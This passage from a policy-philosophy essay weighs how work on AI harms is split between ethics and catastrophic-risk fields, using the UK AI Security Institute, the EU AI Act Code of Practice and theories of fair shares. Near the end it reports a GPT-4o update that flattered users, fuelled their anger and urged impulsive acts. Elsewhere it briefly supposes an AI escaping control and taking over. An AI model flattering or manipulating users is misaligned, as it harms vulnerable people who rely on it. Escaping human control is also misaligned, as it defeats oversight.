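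Murphy's view also has an awkward consequence when Jane and John find two children drowning and each ought to save one. Jane saves one, but John refuses. Jane could easily save the other child too, but under the compliance condition she needn't. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, thought this plainly wrong, yet didn't want to dismiss the unfairness altogether. He argued that Jane's objection to doing more than her share grows stronger as the extra sacrifice increases. A child's life easily outweighs wet clothes. On this view, five funders with 1,000 each have little excuse for withholding an extra 10. If they had only 25 each, the extra 10 would take two-fifths of their money and the objection would be serious.

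Horton and Murphy also disagreed about whether "unfair" is the right word. Murphy pointed out that a principle requiring everyone to do more when others do less applies the same rule to everybody, so it isn't unfair in the usual sense. In reply, Horton gave the example of a prison warden who promises extra rations for a month's extra work and then demands a second month. The warden treats each prisoner unfairly even if he does it to all of them.

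Other philosophers separate the duty to fill the gap from the question of who is to blame for it. Anja Karnein argued in "Putting Fairness in Its Place" (2014) that the unfairness counts against the people who left the gap, who may owe compensation to those who filled it, and is no reason against filling it. Zofia Stemplowska, in "Doing More Than One's Fair Share" (2016), also defended a duty to do more when others default.

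Finley (2023) develops this complaint in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, arguing that a person who does nothing wrongs both the people she should have rescued and the rescuers who had to do her share. The willing funders must therefore take up at least some of the slack, though Finley doesn't say how much, and they have a grievance against the five who refused. Finley's real-world example is Italy, which began a naval rescue operation after a ship carrying around 500 migrants sank off Lampedusa in 2013, and then asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. Italy could believe it had a duty to rescue people and still complain about doing so alone.

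Someone who refuses to help might say that her contribution would have made no difference. Finley imagines six drowning children and three swimmers, who can each save two easily and three at most. One swimmer saves three, while the other two, Smith and Jones, save nobody. Jones points out that Smith was never going to help, so the willing swimmer would have saved three whatever Jones did. Finley answers that Jones still ignored a good reason to act, and that the two refusals together caused the extra burden. The same answer applies to a foundation that says its grant would be too small to reduce anyone else's burden.

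Finley's view is the most persuasive of these because it doesn't make the victims suffer for unfairness among funders. Murphy is right that the willing funders have a complaint, but they can take it up with the funders who refused, and the people in need can't wait for them to settle it.

### When funders disagree about the risk

In these examples, everyone knows which children are drowning. Funders disagree about who is in danger from AI, so a funder that stays out of a field may not be shirking.

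Finley considers a duty that people can meet in more than one way. In one example, Italy is rescuing migrants at sea, Bulgaria is rescuing them on land, and France is doing nothing, so Italy complains. If France then does its full share by helping Bulgaria, Italy no longer has grounds for complaint, though its own burden is as heavy as before. By this reasoning, Coefficient can leave discrimination to the Ford Foundation, and Ford can leave catastrophe to Coefficient, without either wronging the other, as long as each does its full share somewhere.

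Finley assumes, however, that the two rescues are equally worthwhile. A funder who puts the chance of AI catastrophe near zero thinks Coefficient's grants rescue almost no one. Whether a mistaken funder deserves blame then depends partly on how it reached its estimate. Finley borrows David Brink and Dana Nelkin's account of responsibility, which holds that people are blameworthy only if they had a fair opportunity to recognize the wrong and avoid it. A foundation that has studied the evidence and reached a low estimate may be wrong without having neglected its duty. A foundation that never studied the evidence, because the answer might upset its programme, has less excuse. The same applies to a foundation that takes catastrophe seriously but never asks whether its grants make it less likely.

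The two funders can't use disagreement to excuse underfunding work on fraud, because both give fraud the same weight. Each gives 5.6, but a fair share is 10. Even Murphy could criticize them, since under his condition no one may do less than a fair share.

If the discrimination funder gives nothing to fraud, the catastrophe funder, acting alone, would choose to give about 10.5, roughly its fair share. Covering the discrimination funder's share as well would mean giving 20, but by the catastrophe funder's own valuation, the last dollar of that 20 would do about twice as much good if spent against catastrophe.

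This is a better reason to refuse than Murphy's. He worries about the sacrifice that a willing person makes, but a foundation has already set its money aside for others, so it can hardly complain that extra giving is unfair to it. It also has few excuses for not meeting the conditional obligation that limited Ana's choice of job. It can argue that the money does more good elsewhere, but that argument is only as convincing as its estimates. A public body may have less freedom to make this argument, because it spends money that people had to pay.

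The catastrophe funder can also promise in advance to match every dollar that the discrimination funder gives to work on fraud, which is better for it than giving 20 without complaint or giving 10 and complaining. Each dollar from the discrimination funder then brings two to the work, so the best amount for it to give, by its own valuation, rises to exactly 10. The catastrophe funder also gives 10, so the work gets the 20 that both wanted, and the two funders don't have to agree about the chance of catastrophe.

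## The British institute that stopped working on bias

In 2025, the British government narrowed the work of its AI Safety Institute. It had to give a better reason for leaving a harm alone than a foundation would need, because a government owes protection to everyone it governs, while a foundation may choose its causes.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the institute in 2023 to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. The institute would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. "It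 will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech," Kyle wrote. He said his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was dealing with those issues in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition, and work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are safe and fit for use.

The new remit doesn't exactly follow the division between AI ethics work and catastrophic risk work. Kyle kept the danger that AI models might cause harm without anyone misusing them, but the remit also covers fraud and child sexual abuse, crimes that people already commit with AI. Specialist funders can underfund shared concerns such as fraud, so the institute may fill a gap there.

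Critics worried that the government had left out bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, recalled scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Birtwistle said it was unclear whether any plan to deal with such harms remained. That complaint would be much weaker if another public body had taken over the work.

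Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, welcomed signs that the renamed British institute might examine military uses of AI, but feared that systems would be approved "before they are ready" after only superficial checks. Khlaaf wanted evaluators to be independent of partnerships with industry.

The institute has become influential since then. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham read parts of a letter from its directors to a parliamentary committee. The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In it, Burnham called the institute "a global asset". Concentrating on security may have helped the institute gain this influence, but its directors could probably have sent the same letter even if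 a few of their colleagues had been testing models for bias.

### Rawls on leaving justice to institutions

Rawls's institutional division of labour is an account of when people may leave some of the work of justice to others. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he applied principles of justice first to the basic structure, meaning a society's main political and economic institutions, such as the courts, the tax system and the rules of property, taken as one system. He started there because these institutions affect people's chances in life deeply and from birth.

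The essay "The Basic Structure as Subject" adds another reason. Even if everyone starts with a fair share of property and makes only fair deals, luck and inheritance may after a few generations leave some families with most of the wealth and others with no real opportunities. Stricter rules for individual deals wouldn't help, because buyers and sellers can't work out how one deal will combine with millions of others. Institutions therefore have to keep correcting the overall result, for instance by taxing inheritance. Rawls called the fair conditions they preserve background justice.

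Hiring software can cause a similar problem. Suppose ten employers each use a different method of choosing staff, and each method wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten employers reject the same good applicant is one in ten billion. If they all buy the same model, which makes the same mistake about the same person, the chance rises to one in ten. No employer has a higher error rate than before, and none of them can see that all ten have rejected the same good applicants, though a regulator who examines all ten could.

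When institutions make the necessary corrections, individuals are freer. A baker can set prices without calculating their effect on the national distribution of wealth, and parents can spend money on their own children. Individuals must still obey just laws and do their part to support just institutions.

In "Egalitarian Liberalism as Moral Pluralism" (2005), Samuel Scheffler interpreted this division as a way to honour different values. Justice requires impartial treatment of everyone, while friendship and family life involve caring more about some people than others. Scheffler didn't think either could be reduced to the other. If institutions are mainly responsible for justice, people can be good friends and parents without making their society unfair.

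### Extending the idea to government agencies

Rawls put institutions on one side of the division, and individuals and private associations on the other. The AI Security Institute and the regulators that deal with discrimination are all institutions, so Rawls's argument doesn't show that one of them may leave part of justice to another. Anyone who extends the argument to agencies needs a separate defence.

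An appeal to freedom can't provide that defence, because an agency, unlike the baker, has no life of its own to lead. Its scientists do, but they can look for another job if they dislike its remit.

A better defence is that the duty to protect people belongs to the state as a whole. A city owes its residents clean water and protection from fire, but the same department needn't provide both. Separate agencies may serve people better because their work calls for different methods. A scientist who discovers how to get weapon instructions out of a model should keep the details secret, whereas a rejected job applicant needs someone to state openly what went wrong. The same staff may also find it awkward to ask a company for help with their research and then investigate it for breaking equality law.

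An institute that avoids disputes over bias and freedom of speech may also be more likely to survive a change of government, because parties disagree more about those subjects than about whether to prevent biological attacks. A Conservative prime minister founded this institute, and Labour governments have kept it. Scheffler's idea is also of some use here, since a government can honour both security and equality by making different agencies responsible for them.

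An institute may leave bias aside only if another body is actually covering it, just as a baker may ignore the distribution of wealth because institutions are correcting it. A plan to cover bias later isn't enough, because it doesn't help someone whom a biased model rejects this year. The other body needs the skill to find bias, the legal power to make an employer or developer correct it, and enough money to do both.

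The state is responsible for protecting the public, and Sunak had publicly promised protection to the people whom biased systems harm. This makes the government different from McMahan's firefighter, who moves his own net to catch other people, though someone might argue that the government also only stopped offering help. The government may withdraw its protection if another organization is ready to provide it.

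### Objections from Cohen, Murphy and Porter

G. A. Cohen attacked the division between institutions and personal choices in "Where the Action Is" (1997) and later in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). Rawls's difference principle allows economic inequality only if it benefits the worst off. Suppose a doctor would be happy to work full time for £60,000 but refuses to do so for less than £200,000. The higher salary then benefits poor patients, who would otherwise get fewer appointments, but it is necessary only because the doctor insists on it. Cohen concluded that a just society needs both fair laws and people who care about equality in their own choices.

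Cohen also questioned where the basic structure ends. If institutions matter because they deeply affect people's lives, then habits in families and workplaces matter for the same reason. A manager may follow every hiring rule and still quietly prefer people from a familiar background.

Cheng (2020), in *Elements of Equality*, defends Rawls by appealing to freedom. Citizens have a fundamental interest in forming, revising and pursuing their own plans of life, and they may do so as long as they meet the demands of just institutions. This defence is reasonable for a doctor who wants to work part time and paint, but weaker for one who is only bargaining. It doesn't protect an agency at all, because the institute's scientists decide which dangers to test for as public servants, not as private citizens with their own plans. Cohen's objection is therefore more serious for the institute than for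 the baker.

Liam Murphy, who argued for a limit on what willing donors owe when others refuse to give, made a broader objection in "Institutions and the Demands of Justice" (1998). He rejected what he called "dualism", the view that institutions and people need different fundamental principles. He defended monism, the view that any fundamental principle for judging institutions also applies to people's conduct. On this view, institutions are tools people use to achieve justice.

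The difference matters most in an unjust society. Suppose a rich woman can spend £10,000 on a campaign for fairer taxes, which will probably fail, or give the money directly to poor families. If her duty is to promote just institutions, she apparently ought to choose the campaign even when the gift would do far more good. Murphy found this implausible. A dualist can reply that institutions and people seem to follow different rules, since a tax official may not favour her own children but a mother may. Murphy can answer that one deeper principle might explain both rules.

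Neither side of this dispute gives the institute an excuse. The institute and the regulators are all institutions, so even a dualist would judge them by the same principles. Murphy also accepted that dividing the work can be a good means to justice, so a monist would approve of a narrow remit when the division works and want to change it when it doesn't.

Thomas Porter argued in "The Division of Moral Labour and the Basic Structure Restriction" (2009) that the moral division of labour people attribute to Rawls plays no role in his theory and, in particular, doesn't justify restricting principles of justice to the basic structure. Cohen's position gives this some support. He agreed that people may give their own interests some extra weight, as in the prerogative that might let Ana stay in advertising, but he still applied justice to their choices. So a person can want to leave room for other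 values without thinking that justice applies only to institutions.

Porter's objection counts against Scheffler's reading of Rawls, but it doesn't affect the argument that fair deals can add up to an unfair result, which someone must then correct. The condition on narrow remits depends on that argument and on the state's duty to its citizens, so it still holds even if Porter is right.

### Whether anyone else covers bias

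According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the competition that Kyle named in the letter began in 2023, gave more than £465,000 to four projects and ended in March 2025, weeks after the letter. DSIT reported the findings that December.

The projects did useful work. Coefficient Systems, a British company unrelated to Coefficient Giving, gave nine language models sets of almost identical CVs with names that suggested different ethnic groups. The models showed racial and gender bias, but its direction depended on the job. One model favoured black candidates and women for a human resources post, and Asian candidates and men for a software engineering post. An auditor who only averaged results across all jobs might have missed much of this, because opposite biases partly cancel out.

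Researchers at King's College London studied a model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients. It performed worse for people with short medical records, and its training data included too few women. The researchers changed the model's design and added clinical guidelines to reduce these problems. A team at the Alan Turing Institute studied a model that judges the tone of financial news and found no significant disparity between richer and poorer regions of the world. DSIT's conclusion that every project had found some bias therefore seems a little too strong.

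But the Challenge paid people to develop methods and had no power to make an employer stop using a biased model. None of its four projects was about freedom of speech, which Kyle had also removed from the institute's work. Kyle described the AI assurance work as ensuring that the economy adopts AI "safely and responsibly", which is too general to show who would check a hiring model.

The budgets give some idea of the government's priorities. The institute's figures come from a spending plan that DSIT (2025) published in October 2025.

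| Body or programme | Money | Period | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025–26 | All its work |
| AI Security Institute, as planned in 2025 | £60 million a year | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | All its work |
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Over £465,000 | 2023 to March 2025 | Four projects on bias |
| Data protection regulator | £106.4 million | 2025–26 | All its work, mostly on subjects other than AI |
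| Equality regulator | About £17 million a year | Early 2020s | All its work on equality and human rights |

The institute's planned budget figures are already too low. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, as much as two years of its planned budget.

At its 2025–26 rate, the institute would spend the cost of the whole Challenge in less than three days. But regulators do most of the official work on discrimination by AI, so that comparison is unfair to the government. The regulators' role is the best defence of the decision, though Kyle didn't mention them in his letter.

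The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, enforces a law that requires organizations to use personal data fairly. The £106.4 million in the ICO's *Financial Report* (2026) also paid for work on subjects such as nuisance calls and website cookies. The ICO would have had to spend 62% of that money on AI to match the institute's budget.

The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the regulator had published summaries of audits of facial recognition at several police forces. It was also working with the welfare department on automated decisions and seeking assurances about data protection from 11 major AI developers.

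The ICO's work on hiring comes closest to what the institute dropped. Its staff spoke to more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*, published that month. Many of them were probably letting software make important decisions without meaningful human involvement, and with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The ICO told employers to expand their monitoring for bias, but made clear that it had not conducted an audit or investigation. All the employers had volunteered to talk, and any that suspected their software was badly biased had good reason not to.

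The ICO also has other aims to balance. In January 2026 two ministers asked it for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation". The ICO (2026) responded by promising guidance on AI agents, support for consumers and a code of practice on AI. In March the government had still not finished the legislation requiring that code, so the government was partly responsible for how soon the ICO could act.

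The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) is a closer match for work on bias, because it enforces the law against discrimination. But its *Strategic Plan 2025–28* reported that its budget had fallen since 2010 while its duties had grown. The commission has also said it lacks the resources to regulate AI as it would wish, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*. The Future Governance Forum's *Vital institutions 01* (2026) called for major reforms of the commission and listed austerity cuts as one source of its difficulties.

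The commission can still get results. In 2023–24 the EHRC supported an Uber Eats courier who alleged that the company's facial recognition checks were racially discriminatory, and the courier won a settlement. The case was one of 45, on all subjects, that the commission supported that year. Helping people case by case works best when they know something has gone wrong. The courier knew about the checks, but an applicant rejected by a hiring model may never find out that software made the decision.

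So the Challenge does not meet the condition, and the regulators meet it only in part. They have legal powers, and the ICO has a substantial budget. The clearest gap is technical testing of general-purpose models for discrimination before thousands of employers start using them. Neither regulator describes doing this regularly, and asking developers for assurances is no substitute. Catastrophic risk has almost the opposite problem, because the institute has money and expert testers but is a research organization, not a regulator.

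Closing the gap wouldn't require equal budgets. Coefficient Systems tested nine models with only part of £465,000. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires rarer expertise and tighter security. But if bias tests are cheap, the government has less excuse for failing to ensure they are done.

### What the institute's scientists owe

A scientist at the institute might know how to test models for bias but no longer have that as part of the job. In Rawls's view, this scientist, like everyone else, has a natural duty of justice to support just institutions and help create those that are missing. Valentini argues in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances* that this duty demands less than people usually suppose.

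Valentini separates justice from beneficence, the duty to use one's own resources to help others. If Carl has paid Jenny's company to deliver his food, he can demand it as a right. If Jenny meets a hungry stranger abroad, she ought to help him, but he has no right to her money.

Valentini then imagines a university where rigid contracts prevent staff from covering for absent colleagues, so some students miss classes. About 70% of the staff campaign for better contracts, while 30% do nothing. The campaigners could succeed alone with some extra effort. Valentini thinks the students can complain about the university and the staff who do nothing, but not about campaigners who stop once they have done their fair share. This would change if everyone's job already included covering for colleagues. Beneficence may still require the campaigners to do more, although the students can't demand it.

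Valentini's subject is poverty, but the reasoning also applies to discrimination, which people have a right not to suffer. Rejected applicants can demand protection from the state, which is able to provide it, but they can't demand that one scientist do the state's work in her spare time. She owes a fair share of the effort to reform the system, which might mean writing a memo to her director about the missing tests. If her job includes telling other agencies about problems she notices, she must do that too.

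The argument has the uncomfortable result that a person's duty of justice becomes lighter as more people neglect theirs. John, a shopkeeper, could delay refurbishing his shop and give the money to a campaign for social justice, but he can be almost certain that the campaign won't get the wide support it needs. Valentini says that justice doesn't require him to waste his money. If he is in doubt about the outcome, though, he should show that he is willing to take part, since others may be waiting for someone to join them. Beneficence also requires him to give more to charity, because he can afford to with the money he saves.

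The scientist can rarely use John's excuse. Writing a memo takes an afternoon, and she can't be sure that her director will ignore it. The government can't use the excuse at all, because it can pay for the tests without waiting for anyone else. If a small team cost £2 million a year (an invented figure), that would be about 3% of the £60 million planned for the institute.

### Who may decide

The institute is a directorate of DSIT, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so a minister can change its priorities without new legislation. The ICO and the EHRC have statutory duties, which a minister can't cancel by announcement.

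There are good reasons to give ministers this freedom. They answer to Parliament, see secret intelligence about threats and can act quickly when the technology changes. A later minister could restore the work on bias as easily as Kyle removed it. Kyle wrote that the new focus matched what the public expected of such an institute, but gave no evidence for this.

Even good evidence of public support would not have settled the matter, because discrimination often harms minorities, who can lose every vote about whether to protect them. That is a strong reason to put their protection in statute and to make a commission with some independence from ministers responsible for it. The commission still depends on the government for money, so ministers can weaken the protection without changing the law.

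A minister may therefore decide what the institute should study, but shouldn't be the only judge of whether someone else covers the work it drops. Before the change takes effect, the minister could name the body that will take over, its budget and the date of its first report. A parliamentary committee could then ask that body whether it can do the work. The committee should also hear from groups that represent rejected applicants, because they know which protections fail in practice. Parliament could also write duties about both kinds of harm into a single law, as the European Union has done, which would leave less to one minister's judgment.

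Such hearings would have some precedent, since the Joint Committee on Human Rights has questioned the EHRC and two other regulators about the difficulties of regulating AI. If a committee had held one before the institute's remit changed, it could have learned that the Fairness Innovation Challenge had only weeks left.

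## The European law that covers both kinds of harm

The British government could drop bias from its institute's work because no law required the institute to cover it. One alternative is to cover both kinds of harm in a single law and make public authorities responsible for both. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a good test of this approach. It applies to biased hiring software and to models that might help someone make a biological weapon.

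### Two sets of duties

Some of the Act's duties apply to AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage risks to people's fundamental rights and check its data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Public authorities and some private companies must assess the effects on people's rights before they use a high-risk system.

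Other duties apply to companies that make general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. The makers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risk". The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models and can spread at scale through the products that firms build on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their effects on health, safety, security, "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". Large-scale discrimination could qualify if it is specific to those capabilities. Much of the later argument was about that condition.

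Even this law splits supervision between authorities. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. If a firm builds hiring software on a general-purpose model and the software discriminates, the case concerns both the AI Office and a national authority, and each might assume that the other is dealing with it.

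### How discrimination lost its place in the Code

The definition is too general for a company to follow step by step, so 13 independent experts wrote a Code of Practice for the Commission. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version to 10 July 2025.

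The table compares the official texts, including the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the final safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. "Weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Discrimination | Privacy |
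|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Must assess | May add to the list |
| Second draft | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination | Must assess | Must consider |
| Third draft | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | For "potential consideration" | For "potential consideration" |
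| Final Code | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Must consider | Must consider |

In the early drafts, discrimination was the only infringement of fundamental rights with its own entry on the mandatory list, although the entry on manipulation also mentioned risks to rights. The list never included privacy or sexual images made of people without their consent. Some accounts of the dispute are therefore too broad. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, for example, wrote that the early drafts had included infringements of fundamental rights among the core risks.

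Under the final Code, a company that "must consider" a risk may not have to test its model for it. The company first lists the risks that its model could pose, drawing on examples that include discrimination and risks to privacy and freedom of expression. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic under the legal definition. Those risks go through the Code's full process, which includes testing the model. Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation always go through that process, but a company can drop discrimination at the decision stage, before anyone has tested the model for it.

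### Why the drafters moved it

In a note to the third draft, the drafters called the risks they had removed serious but "better addressed" by other parts of the Act and by other laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters also reasoned that a model's maker can't know all the uses other firms will find for it, so those firms should be responsible.

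*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European office of the digital rights group CDT, reviews those other laws and identifies gaps in each. Suppose a small firm builds a CV ranker on another company's model. The firm must manage risks to applicants' rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own software or by giving users technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the firm probably can't remove it. The draft code also didn't require the model's maker to tell the firm what steps the maker had taken to detect bias in the training data. The law on online platforms requires risk assessments only for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model makers don't run one.

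The Ada Lovelace Institute compared the models to car engines, which regulators check once instead of certifying every vehicle that uses them. The comparison is only partly fair, because in the British tests of almost identical CVs, the same model favoured different groups for different jobs. A model that passes a general test for bias might still discriminate in a particular use, so both the maker and the hiring firm need to test it.

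The drafters had once thought that model makers could meaningfully assess the risk of discrimination. This was one of their criteria for choosing the risks in the second draft, and they included discrimination on that list but had removed it three months later.

Another argument for the change, a legal one, was that discrimination isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, because much simpler software discriminates too. CDT replied by citing research in which larger models processed African American English better but could show more prejudice against it. That research shows that some bias can grow with a model's size, but not that it is specific to the most advanced models. However, the drafters kept cyberattacks on the list, even though less advanced models can also help people write malicious code.

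They could have given a better reason. The final Code lists features that count towards treating a risk as systemic, such as harm that spreads quickly, is hard to reverse, or needs only a few people to cause it. An engineered virus has all of these. A biased hiring model can affect many people but mostly lacks these features. Its maker can correct it after release, though the applicants it has already rejected will seldom get the jobs. This is a good reason to test for weapons first, but it doesn't justify omitting a much cheaper test for bias.

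Child protection groups, digital rights groups and academics objected together in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), joined by The Future Society and Pour Demain, two organizations that work on the risks of advanced AI. The letter pointed out that many companies' existing safety frameworks, including Meta's and Google's, omitted bias and discrimination. It was responding to another argument for the draft, that companies would find it easier to comply if the Code resembled those frameworks. This is the most worrying part of the dispute for anyone who defends specialization. A company may have reasons to let its safety team concentrate on catastrophes, but if regulators then copy the team's list, the company's choice also determines which risks regulators address on the public's behalf.

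Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act also complained that the draft presented mandatory duties as "entirely voluntary" (Fortune, 2025). This was slightly overstated, since by CDT's account companies still had to consider foreseeable risks to rights. But they could then decide not to assess those risks, which was close to what the lawmakers feared.

The final Code satisfied some of the critics. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said the lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. An industry association still thought the text too prescriptive. The human rights group WITNESS, in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), called it more balanced than the drafts but remained concerned that private companies' interests had come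 first.

### What the Omnibus delayed and what it banned

The drafters' appeal to other parts of the Act became weaker in 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for uses such as hiring and credit were delayed by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, were postponed to 2 August 2028.

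The Commission had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed were late, as was its own guidance. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* records that draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk appeared on 19 May 2026, less than three months before the original deadline. In *Open Letter*, experts and rights organizations objected that the Commission had gone far beyond the "technical changes" it was supposed to make.

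The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, the AI Office can enforce them against new models from August 2026 and older ones from August 2027. The AI Office can therefore already act against the maker of a new model who ignores the risk of losing control of it. Nobody can yet use the Act's high-risk rules against a firm whose hiring software is biased, although ordinary equality and data protection law still applies.

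The same amendment brought faster action on another present harm. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In March 2025 the drafters of the Code had listed both harms only for potential consideration. The later ban shows that a law covering both present and catastrophic harms doesn't always put catastrophes first. These harms were probably easier to act on because a ban needs fewer technical standards and almost nobody defends the apps.

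### Whether the harms can be separated

The drafters assumed that model makers could deal with weapons while hiring firms dealt with discrimination. This assumption is called separability: people can reduce two kinds of harm independently and so divide the work without loss. The British remit also depended on it, as does any researcher who leaves the other field's harms to that field's specialists.

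In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh challenged the assumption by distinguishing decisive from accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden and obvious event, such as a superintelligent AI escaping control and taking over. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and violations of rights build up and reinforce one another. They erode institutions until a shock that society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

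Years of fake videos and unexplained automated decisions could teach a country's people to distrust the news, the courts and election results. If a cyberattack then cut off the electricity for two weeks and many people thought the government had staged it, they might ignore official instructions, which could make the crisis much worse.

A simple formula shows why this matters for dividing the work:

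*Chance of collapse = (chance of a severe shock) × (chance that institutions fail when it comes)*

The percentages below are invented. Catastrophic risk work halves the chance of a shock, and AI ethics work makes institutions less likely to fail.

| Work done | Chance of a severe shock | Chance that institutions fail | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Catastrophic risk work only | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
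| AI ethics work only | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Both | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

Catastrophic risk work lowers the chance of collapse by 2.5 percentage points if institutions are weak, but by only 0.5 points if AI ethics work has already strengthened them. So neither group can tell how much good its work does without knowing what the other has achieved. They can still divide the tasks, with one team protecting the power grid and another exposing election fraud, but whoever divides the money between them has to consider the work of both.

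In a decisive catastrophe, institutions would fail almost regardless of how strong they were, so the second factor stays near 100%. AI ethics work therefore hardly changes the result, and the work can be split between the two fields without loss.

People who think the harms are mostly separate can point to engineered pandemics. To prevent one, specialists might test whether a model gives useful help with dangerous viruses, make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers, and stockpile masks. This work takes virologists and secure laboratories, and an expert on employment discrimination would have little to contribute. Nor does it help an applicant whom a biased model has rejected. The harms are somewhat connected, because people follow health advice more readily when they trust the authorities, but fixing hiring software would be a very indirect way to raise vaccination rates.

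Whether the two kinds of harm can be separated therefore depends on the particular harms. Kasirzadeh's argument is strongest for manipulation, surveillance and cyberattacks, which plausibly make one another worse. It is weaker for biased hiring, since nobody has measured how much that erodes institutions, and societies have recovered from wars and depressions that badly damaged their institutions. Discrimination also matters without a link to catastrophe, because the applicant has grounds for complaint even if society remains stable.

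The Code dispute shows a more ordinary way for separability to fail. The firm with the CV ranker and the expert who tests for dangerous knowledge of viruses both use the same model, and its maker is best placed to change how it is trained. The maker has to build a process for testing for weapons risks anyway, so adding tests for bias should cost relatively little. This is a good reason to require the maker to test for both harms, even if different employees run the tests.

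### Ranking harms in public

Officials still ranked the two kinds of harm, even though one law covers both. The Code placed discrimination below weapons and loss of control, and the Omnibus then delayed the rules that were supposed to cover discrimination. Some ranking was unavoidable because the AI Office has too few staff to examine every risk equally closely.

The European officials did more of their ranking in public than the British government did. Anyone can compare the drafts, find the month in which the drafters took discrimination off the mandatory list, and read their reason. Critics could also cite a legal definition that mentions fundamental rights, while critics of the British institute could only object to a minister's decision. The final Code moved partway back towards the critics' position. Their letters may have helped, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

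The process was less open towards the end. Andrews reports that Benifei and four other members of the European Parliament complained of last-minute changes, including the removal of some public transparency provisions. They said nobody had consulted Parliament about them, while most model makers had reportedly received the full text. A single law also gives lobbyists one target, and one amendment delayed the rules on hiring software in all 27 member countries.

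Individual officials can still specialize under a shared mandate, so the AI Office can employ virologists who never work on hiring discrimination. But for general-purpose models, the Office itself can't answer a complaint about discrimination by saying it belongs to another field. It has to explain why other risks came first, and the Commission has to defend that explanation to the European Parliament.

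The companies' own rankings of risks are harder to question, because each signatory decides privately whether discrimination by its model is a systemic risk and reports to the AI Office. The Office could ask every signatory to publish its decision and reasons. Rejected applicants and the groups that represent them could then challenge a company that had never tested its model for bias.

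## Chatbots and users in distress: a harm divided between the fields

Specialists who leave other harms to other specialists assume that someone specializes in every serious harm. That assumption is doubtful for the harm to people who become dependent on chatbots or turn to them in a mental health crisis. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh divide this harm between their two lists of risks, putting emotional over-reliance under ethics and sycophancy, or flattery, under safety.

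### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff saw the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

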